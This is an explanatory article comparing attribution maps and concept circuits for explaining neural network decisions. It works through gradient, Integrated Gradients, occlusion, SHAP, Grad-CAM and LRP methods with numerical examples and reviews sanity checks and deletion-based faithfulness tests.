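# Attribution maps and concept circuits: two ways to explain a neural network's decision

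## What can an explanation of a model's decision tell us?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure sets, not from rules that a programmer writes. An image classifier, for example, is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Its developers can print out every number that went into a decision and still not know why the photograph got one label and not another. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such models work internally, try to turn those numbers into explanations that a person can follow and check.

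Two widely used kinds of explanation are the attribution map and the concept circuit. An attribution map gives each part of the input (a pixel, an image patch, a word) a score for its contribution to one output of the model. For photographs, people usually display it as a heatmap over the picture. A concept circuit is a graph whose nodes are concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "wheel" or "fur", and that some unit or direction inside the network responds to. Each edge measures how strongly one concept affects a concept in a later layer or the output.

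### A freight car covered in graffiti

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, has a class called "freight car". Many photographs in this class show graffiti, and models trained on them can learn to associate graffiti with the label, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a graffiti-covered freight car. It may have done so for the wrong reason, since the score could have come from the wheels and the steel box, from the graffiti, or from some mixture.

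Graffiti is a spurious correlation here, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) distinguish three degrees of this problem in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. A cue is merely correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it. It becomes spurious once the classifier has learned to use it as evidence for the class, and harmful if it is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent. For example, a feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Four ImageNet models labelled photographs of feeders without any hummingbird as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder.

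Test accuracy can easily miss this, because the test photographs tend to pair the same cue with the same label. The fault then appears in deployment. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that generalised badly from one hospital to another because it had learned to identify the hospital its training data came from. To catch such a fault before deployment, we need to know what the score depended on, and we need some vocabulary for that.

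### From pixels to scores

A neural network computes in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers (for an image, the red, green and blue values of every pixel), and the output layer holds one score per class. The hidden layers between them consist of neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation. In a simple network, a neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. An active neuron therefore raises the total of a later neuron if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that works this way to detect cars, responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

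The score for a class, before any rescaling, is its logit. In many classifiers it is a plain weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on input $x$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight from that neuron to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax then converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It matters whether we explain the logit or the probability, because the probability of "freight car" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits for this reason when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

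An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Three neurons in the last hidden layer respond to graffiti, containers and wheels. Their activations are 4, 3 and 2, and their weights into the "freight car" logit are 1.5, 1 and 1. With a constant of zero, the logit is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. The runner-up, "trailer truck", has a logit of 8.

The gradient of the logit is its rate of change with respect to each earlier number in the network. For the graffiti neuron it is 1.5, so raising that activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.15. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Setting the graffiti neuron to zero cuts the logit from 11 to 5. If the score for "trailer truck" stays at 8, the label changes to "trailer truck", which shows that the original, correct answer depended on the graffiti.

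In this small example, the gradient predicts the effect of the ablation exactly (1.5 × 4 = 6) because the logit is a weighted sum of neuron activations. When there are several layers in between, each of which sets negative totals to zero, the logit is no longer a linear function of the earlier activations. The gradient then describes the effect of small changes around the current input, and may poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely.

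The example also assumes that one neuron stands for graffiti and nothing else, but real neurons often respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues report one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they call such neurons polysemantic. Researchers therefore often treat a concept as a direction, a particular weighted combination of many neurons, and find these directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Many papers call these directions "features" or "latents" instead of concepts.

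### Transformers

Today's large language models and many image models are transformers, which work on tokens. In text, tokens are words or pieces of words, and in images they are square patches. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 196 image tokens. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) puts the usual figure for language models at 10 to 20, but this is realistic only for the short prompts used in circuit studies. Vision transformers often add one more token, called CLS, which gathers information about the whole image for the classifier.

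Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that passes through a stack of blocks. A block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes how much to draw from each of the others, then brings over a mixture in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of ordinary neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector is a running sum of everything that the blocks have written so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and the view of a transformer built around it goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes on that paper, one block amounts to two additions:

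$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, each $h$ is one of several attention heads that run in parallel, and $m$ is the MLP.

The additions make a circuit easier to trace. Every later block can read what one block writes into the stream unless something cancels it, so a concept in layer 2 can directly affect a concept in layer 9. Attention makes tracing harder because, after a few rounds of mixing, the vector at one patch's position can contain evidence from the far side of the picture. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, therefore warn against inferring a concept's meaning from the patch where it is active.

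### Where, what and how

Kim and colleagues divide explaining a vision model into three questions: where the evidence arises, what the model encodes, and how its internal computations assemble that evidence. In the freight car example, these questions have clearly different answers.

An attribution map shows where in the image the score came from. Suppose the map is bright over the painted side of the wagon and dark over the sky and the track. If the map is accurate, a reader can conclude that the score depended on the bright pixels. But the paint and the container wall occupy the same pixels, so even a perfectly accurate map is compatible with either a classifier that responded to the graffiti or one that responded to a large steel box. Smaller pixels or a sharper heatmap would not distinguish between them.

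*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) traces the map's loss of information to the way it sums values. In a convolutional network, an older type of image model, the same detectors run at every position, so a layer's activations form a block with two axes for position and a third for the detector, or channel. A saliency map, a common attribution map that highlights influential pixels, in effect sums over the channels at each position, which discards the information about which detector mattered there. Summing over positions instead would preserve that information but lose the locations.

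An explanation that answers "what" lists the concepts active inside the model: graffiti, container and wheel, and quite possibly gravel and sky. Separate entries for graffiti and container distinguish the paint from the steel. The list does not show which concepts affected the answer, because a concept can be active without the output depending on it. Chen and colleagues found concepts that often appear alongside a class even though the model gives them little weight, perhaps because many other classes share them.

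Explaining how a model reached its decision requires the connections between concepts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows a circuit for one image in which graffiti, container and wheel concepts feed a "freight car" concept in the vision transformer's final layer from the layer before. Graffiti has its own node and edge, separate from the container it is painted on. An investigator can test that edge by ablating the graffiti concept. If the edge is real, the ablation should lower the "freight car" score and make photographs of graffiti with no wagon in them less likely to get the label.

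An attribution map shows where in the image the evidence for a decision lies, while a concept circuit shows how the model reached the decision. The circuit also shows which concepts the model used, provided that people have named its nodes correctly, which is a substantial condition. It doesn't show where those concepts appear in the photograph, because both of these studies of vision transformers merge a concept's activity across all the patches into a single node to keep their graphs readable. Chen and colleagues recover the location separately by overlaying each concept's patch-by-patch activation on the image. Someone investigating the freight car would want both a map and a circuit.

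Neither explanation settles whether a model's dependence on a feature is a fault. A circuit can show that graffiti raises the freight car score, but a person has to judge that graffiti is no reason to call something a freight car. That judgement is not always easy. Neuhaus and colleagues do not count every spurious feature as harmful, and they point out that people also use context to become more confident in what they see.

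### From saliency maps to attribution graphs

Both kinds of explanation belong to one line of research. In December 2013 Simonyan and colleagues produced saliency maps for a deep image classifier from the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network. In March 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied attribution to hidden layers, so that a user could ask how much a "floppy ear" detector had contributed to the label "Labrador retriever" and which earlier detectors had fed it. In March 2020 *Zoom In* proposed studying circuits, which are subgraphs of a network with features as nodes and the network's own weights as edges. Olah and colleagues called the paper's claims speculative. In March 2025 *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced attribution graphs for language models. It mainly studied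 an 18-layer model, and a companion paper covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later Anthropic released tools for drawing such graphs on openly available models. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, the company claimed only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

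Despite its name, an attribution graph is a concept circuit, not an attribution map. Its nodes are the concepts active on one prompt, the tokens of that prompt, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the concepts fail to capture. The value of an edge is the activation of its source multiplied by the weight that connects it to its target, like the 4 × 1.5 in the invented example above. The name includes "attribution" because the method attributes each concept's activity to the nodes before it, whereas an attribution map relates only the input to the output. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that computes these graphs, uses "circuit" and "attribution graph" for the same object.

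## How is an attribution map computed?

There are several ways to compute an attribution map, usually for the logit of one class. Some methods measure how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, some divide the logit among the pixels, and others measure how much the logit falls when part of the image is missing. A score of 0.3 therefore means something different depending on the method, even when the heatmaps look alike.

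### Gradients

The simplest map uses only the gradient. Close to a given image $I_0$, the class score $S_c$ behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the absolute value of its weight. A colour pixel has three weights, for red, green and blue, and they used the largest absolute value. A score of 0.3 means that a small change to the pixel's most sensitive colour channel moves the logit by 0.3 times that change. The score isn't a share of the logit, and it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the logit, because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

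Gradient times input comes closer to measuring each pixel's share of the logit. It multiplies the pixel's value by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, as in the freight car example, where an activation of 4 was multiplied by a weight of 1.5. A score of 0.3 means that setting the pixel to zero would lower the logit by 0.3 if the gradient stayed constant along the way, which it usually doesn't in a deep network. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also point to gradient shattering, which makes the gradients of deep models noisy.

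### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A function of two inputs shows what can go wrong:

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

At the input (1, 1), the function $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ equals 1. It has saturated, which means that a slight change to either input leaves $y$ at 1, so both gradients and both gradient-times-input scores are zero. Yet the inputs matter, because $y$ would be 0 if both were 0. A single neuron is enough to produce this behaviour, since $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ equals $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. A graffiti detector that reaches its maximum on a heavily painted wagon would have the same problem.

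Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, accumulating the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

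With (0, 0) as the baseline, the points on the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and the output along it is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Up to $\alpha = 0.5$ the output is still rising, and the gradient for each input is 1. Beyond that point it is 0. So

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{0.5} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = 0.5$$

and by the same calculation $\mathrm{IG}_2 = 0.5$. The two scores add up to 1, exactly the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the output at (0, 0). On an Integrated Gradients map, then, 0.3 means that the pixel accounts for 0.3 of the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the baseline, when all the pixels fade in together.

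A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), each input in the example gets a score of 0.4, because the gradient is 1 at only two of them. The total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, each score is 0.48 and the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this total and adding points if it is too far off. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought it within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

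The choice of baseline affects the map. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. They advise checking that the model's score for the baseline is close to zero, but this isn't sufficient. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, but a map that used it as the baseline would contain artefacts of the photograph. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero for black pixels, so the black parts of a freight car get a score of zero even if the model depends on them.

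For text, each word gets a score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts what type of answer a question requires. "How many" counted towards a numeric answer, as it should, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer.

### Occlusion and SHAP

Occlusion skips gradients altogether. It removes a part of the input, runs the model again and records the change:

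$$\mathrm{score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version of this method by Zeiler and Fergus, who moved a grey patch across the image and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. An attribution of 0.3 means that covering the patch lowers the probability by 30 percentage points, or lowers the logit by 0.3 if the output is a logit.

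Occlusion is easy to interpret, but it requires running the model once for every patch. The filler can also affect the result, since a model trained on very few images with grey squares may respond to the square itself. Occlusion also misses redundant evidence. In the saturated example, setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero leaves $y$ at 1 because the other input is enough alone, so both inputs score zero. A wagon with two graffiti tags, either of which would be enough for the label, could produce the same result.

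Occlusion overcounts when inputs are multiplied together. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Removing any one input reduces the output to zero, so each input gets a score of 24 and the scores total 72.

SHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, avoids both problems by removing features in combination. It builds on Shapley values, which economists use to divide a joint cost or profit among participants. Starting from the baseline, we switch the features to their actual values one after another and note how much the output changes at each switch. Then we average over all the possible orders:

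$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(x_{P_\pi(i)\,\cup\,\{i\}}\big) - F\big(x_{P_\pi(i)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is one order of the $n$ features, $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in that order, and $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ switched on. In the saturated example, whichever input comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. A score of 0.3 means switching the pixel on raises the output by 0.3 on average over all orders.

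Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in this case but not always. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values attribute half of the output to each input, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

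Exact Shapley values take too much computation to be practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the model, and there are far too many possible orders to try them all. Methods used in practice estimate the values from samples. Even so, Achtibat and colleagues ran one of these methods, KernelSHAP, only on vision transformers because it took too much computation for the larger language models.

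### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), gives up fine detail to get maps that differ clearly from class to class. It works in the last convolutional layer, where the detectors respond to things like object parts but still have positions in the image. Each channel $k$ of this layer is a grid of activations $A^k$. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class logit $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each grid, which gives the channel a single weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

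$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose that at one position the graffiti channel has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.2, and a sky channel has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.1. The score there is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.3, so together the two channels favour the class. Each weight is an average over the whole image. The score applies to a position on a coarse grid rather than to a single pixel. In VGG, a common convolutional network, the grid has 14 by 14 positions, each of which stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Interpolation fills in the values between positions.

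Setting negative totals to zero leaves only evidence for the class on the map. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted this because negative positions probably belong to other objects in the picture. In networks that average each channel and feed the averages directly into the class scores, the totals before this step add up to the logit, apart from any constant. In other networks, the totals have no fixed relation to the logit. In many Grad-CAM images, the scores are also rescaled so that the maximum is 1, and a score of 0.3 then means only 30% of the highest score.

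### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the logit as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each neuron passes its share, or relevance, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The usual rule for a layer of weighted sums is the ε-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

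The small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, prevents division by zero. In the freight car example, the logit of 11 splits into relevances of 6 for graffiti, 3 for containers and 2 for wheels. Suppose a painted patch contributed 5 to the graffiti neuron's activation of 4 and a plain patch contributed −1. The neuron's relevance of 6 then splits into 7.5 for the painted patch and −1.5 for the plain one. When a neuron applies a function to its own total, such as replacing negative values with zero, relevance passes through this step unchanged.

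A score of 0.3 means that these splits assigned 0.3 of the logit to the pixel. Removing the pixel would lower the logit by 0.3 only in a purely linear network, where LRP, gradient times input and occlusion against zero all give the same scores.

The constants $b_j$ also receive a share of the relevance, and how we handle that share can change the map completely. At (1, 1), the hidden neuron in $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ is off, so the ε-rule assigns the whole output to the output layer's constant 1 and nothing to the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues mention that a constant's relevance can instead be spread equally over the inputs of its layer. The hidden neuron then receives a relevance of 1, which is split into 1 for each of its two inputs and −1 for its own constant. Spreading the −1 over the two inputs leaves each with 0.5.

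### What should every map satisfy?

With so many methods, one might simply test which is best. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle it, because a strange map may come from a faulty method, a faulty model or the unnatural images used in the test. (The next section looks at how such tests have fared.) They instead proposed axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have:

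- **Sum property:** the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. The paper's own name for this is completeness.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a score other than zero. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.
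- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same map, however different their weights and layers are.

The sum property implies the first part of sensitivity because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole difference in output. Implementation invariance matters because two training runs can produce the same function with different weights, and a map is meant to relate the output to the input. A circuit, by contrast, describes the implementation itself.

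| Method | Computation | Sum property | Sensitivity (first part) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | One backward pass | No | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | One run per part | No | Yes, if the filler is the baseline | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | One run per part, for every order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
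| Grad-CAM | One partial backward pass | No | No | No |
| LRP | One backward pass | Yes, if the constants count | Depends on the constants | No |

Grad-CAM fails implementation invariance because it uses a hidden layer, and networks with the same outputs can have different hidden layers. Sundararajan and colleagues built a counterexample for LRP from two small networks. One sets negative values of $x_1$ to zero and then subtracts 1, while the other subtracts 1 first. A later step makes their outputs identical, but the version of LRP they tested gave the two networks different maps. They wrote that LRP satisfies sensitivity, but the calculation with the constants shows that this is true only under some conventions.

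The three axioms rule out several methods, but they don't determine a single correct map. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and any other path between them would also satisfy the axioms. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the axioms too.

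### Transformers and attention

A transformer's attention weights look like ready-made attribution maps. In formulas, an attention head calculates

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ determine the attention weights $A$, the values $V$ hold the information to be moved, $d$ is the length of a key vector, and $O$ is the result.

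The weights in $A$ are not attributions. They show how much one token draws from another, but not what information it draws. A head may give 90% of its weight to a patch of sky whose value vector contains nothing relevant to "freight car". The weights are also the same whichever class we explain, so they can't separate the evidence for "freight car" from that for "trailer truck". And they leave out the MLPs and everything that passes along the residual stream. Attention rollout, a popular remedy, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace tokens back to the input, but it still ignores the values and the MLPs.

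Gradients and occlusion work on transformers without changes, but LRP needs new rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLPs. AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, covers the whole model. It keeps the ε-rule for most weighted sums, but in vision transformers it reduces noise by using a variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions. It also adds rules for three operations.

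The first operation is the product $AV$. Each entry of $O$ is a sum of products, an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP divides the relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the attention weight and half to the value:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys. Next comes the softmax, where raising one token's weight lowers all the others. Writing $Z$ for the numbers that enter the softmax, the rule for one row is

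$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_j R_{A_j}\Big)$$

Some relevance disappears at this step because a softmax over $N$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/N$ even if all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default as a constant that absorbs a share of the relevance. The last operation, normalisation, rescales each token's vector. A direct linear approximation would assign about 99% of the relevance to a constant, so AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged. A score of 0.3 for a patch or word then has the usual LRP meaning, except that it includes the token's influence on where the model attended. The same backward pass also gives every hidden neuron a score.

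Splitting a product's attribution equally between its two factors can make the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with $x_1 x_2 x_3$. If the output is 24, the rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 6 to each of the others when the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but assigns the 12 to $x_1$ when it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. Both networks compute the same function, so the different scores violate implementation invariance. They also trained two attention networks on handwritten digits, both without a softmax, that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while Integrated Gradients gave both networks identical scores. In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents this regrouping, so the experiment shows that the rule is flawed but not how much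 harm it does in practice.

An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends relevance only through the values. Its explanation therefore leaves out why the model attended where it did, although You et al. found its scores closer to those from occlusion in a small language model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the LRP rules to basic tensor operations instead of layer types, so a program can apply them to the computation graph that standard software already builds.

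### Sharing ratios

LRP hands relevance to individual neurons. Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which Kim and colleagues use for convolutional networks, works with vectors instead. It takes all the channels at one position in a layer as a single vector and calculates how much each position in the layer before contributed to it. If $\hat v_{i \to j}$ is the part of vector $v_j$ that came from position $i$, the sharing ratio is

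$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i \to j},\, v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

If $v_j$ is (3, 4) and two positions contributed (3, 0) and (0, 4), their ratios are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The ratios for a vector always add up to 1, and a contribution that points against the vector has a negative ratio.

SRD applies these ratios layer by layer from the pixels upwards. Each pixel starts with a map that contains only itself, and each later vector gets a map that mixes the maps of its contributors:

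$$\mathrm{iERF}_j = \sum_i \mu_{i \to j}\,\mathrm{iERF}_i$$

A vector's instance-specific effective receptive field is a map of the pixels that produced it in a particular image. To explain a class, SRD combines the maps of the last convolutional layer. The weight for each position is its Grad-CAM score for the class, before negative values are removed, minus its average score over all classes, so a position that supports every class equally gets a weight of zero. Negative weights are also set to zero.

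For example, a pixel that supplied 20% of one final vector would score 0.3 if that vector's score for the class was 1.5 above its average. Because of the subtraction, the final weights need not add up to 1, and the finished map doesn't divide the logit exactly. The last step also relies on Grad-CAM's gradients, though the steps below it use none. For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues replace SRD with AttnLRP. Where they need one number per token, they take the length of the token's vector of scores, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against.

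## How far can an attribution map be trusted?

For most classifiers, nobody knows what the correct map would look like, so researchers have to test attribution maps indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the map changes, delete the pixels the map marks as important, or compare the map with an outline of the object. These tests have exposed faults in popular methods, but critics have also found faults in the tests.

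### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until each had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

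Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through each layer, which gives crisp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a neural network.

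With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a junco in a photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel value, so much of the visible shape comes from the photograph itself. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute scores could therefore mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

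The first objection to the test is that some of its images contain only one object. When the image is a handwritten digit on a black background, the maps of a trained and a random network could both highlight the digit, and both be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it now passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they conclude that a carefully run test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad.

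Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the scoring in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent score, and a noisy method can beat a clean one.

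Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whatever its weights. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, like the residual stream in a transformer. When they randomised single layers of ResNet-34, one such network, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, so an attribution map that changed completely would have been wrong about that network.

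They also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. In the occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which had done better under randomisation. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in this result, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on it. They recommend using the randomisation test only as pass or fail, because it can rule out a method that ignores the weights, but passing it shows very little.

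Sundararajan and Taly had already replied that Integrated Gradients passes if the test uses signed scores. Researchers still run the test on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that scrambling a modified vision transformer changed its maps considerably.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct approach is to check the map against the model's output. *RISE* (2018) introduced two scores for this. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of importance and plots the probability of the class after each step. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, the program adds pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. *RISE* recommends these scores over human ratings because a map can look sensible to people without showing what caused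 the decision.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses a variant for vision transformers. It sets the 196 patches of an image to zero one at a time, first from most to least important and then in the reverse order, and subtracts the first run's area from the second's. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38 (0.55 minus 0.17).

As with occlusion, the model may respond to the filler as well as to the loss of evidence. The problem grows with each deletion, because a photograph with half its patches blacked out is unlike any in the training set. Blurring the pixels or filling them with an average colour makes the image less strange but doesn't remove the problem.

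Insertion has this problem from the first step because it starts from a blank image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for that reason. It also found that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps tend to do well on insertion because they bring in more of the secondary evidence. The two scores can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. In ImageNet results from *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, against 0.28 for LRP, but LRP did better on deletion, with 0.014 against 0.044 (lower is better).

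*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other measures that are also called "faithfulness" but aren't equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Integrated Gradients passes this check by construction.

### Retraining after deletion

One remedy for a model's unfamiliarity with damaged images is to train it on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, train a new network on what remains, and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each attribution method and each amount of deletion. A large drop in accuracy means the deleted pixels held information the new network could not find in the remaining pixels.

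Some well-known methods did badly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. When Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reported a similar result and noted that Integrated Gradients performs poorly even though it satisfies the axioms.

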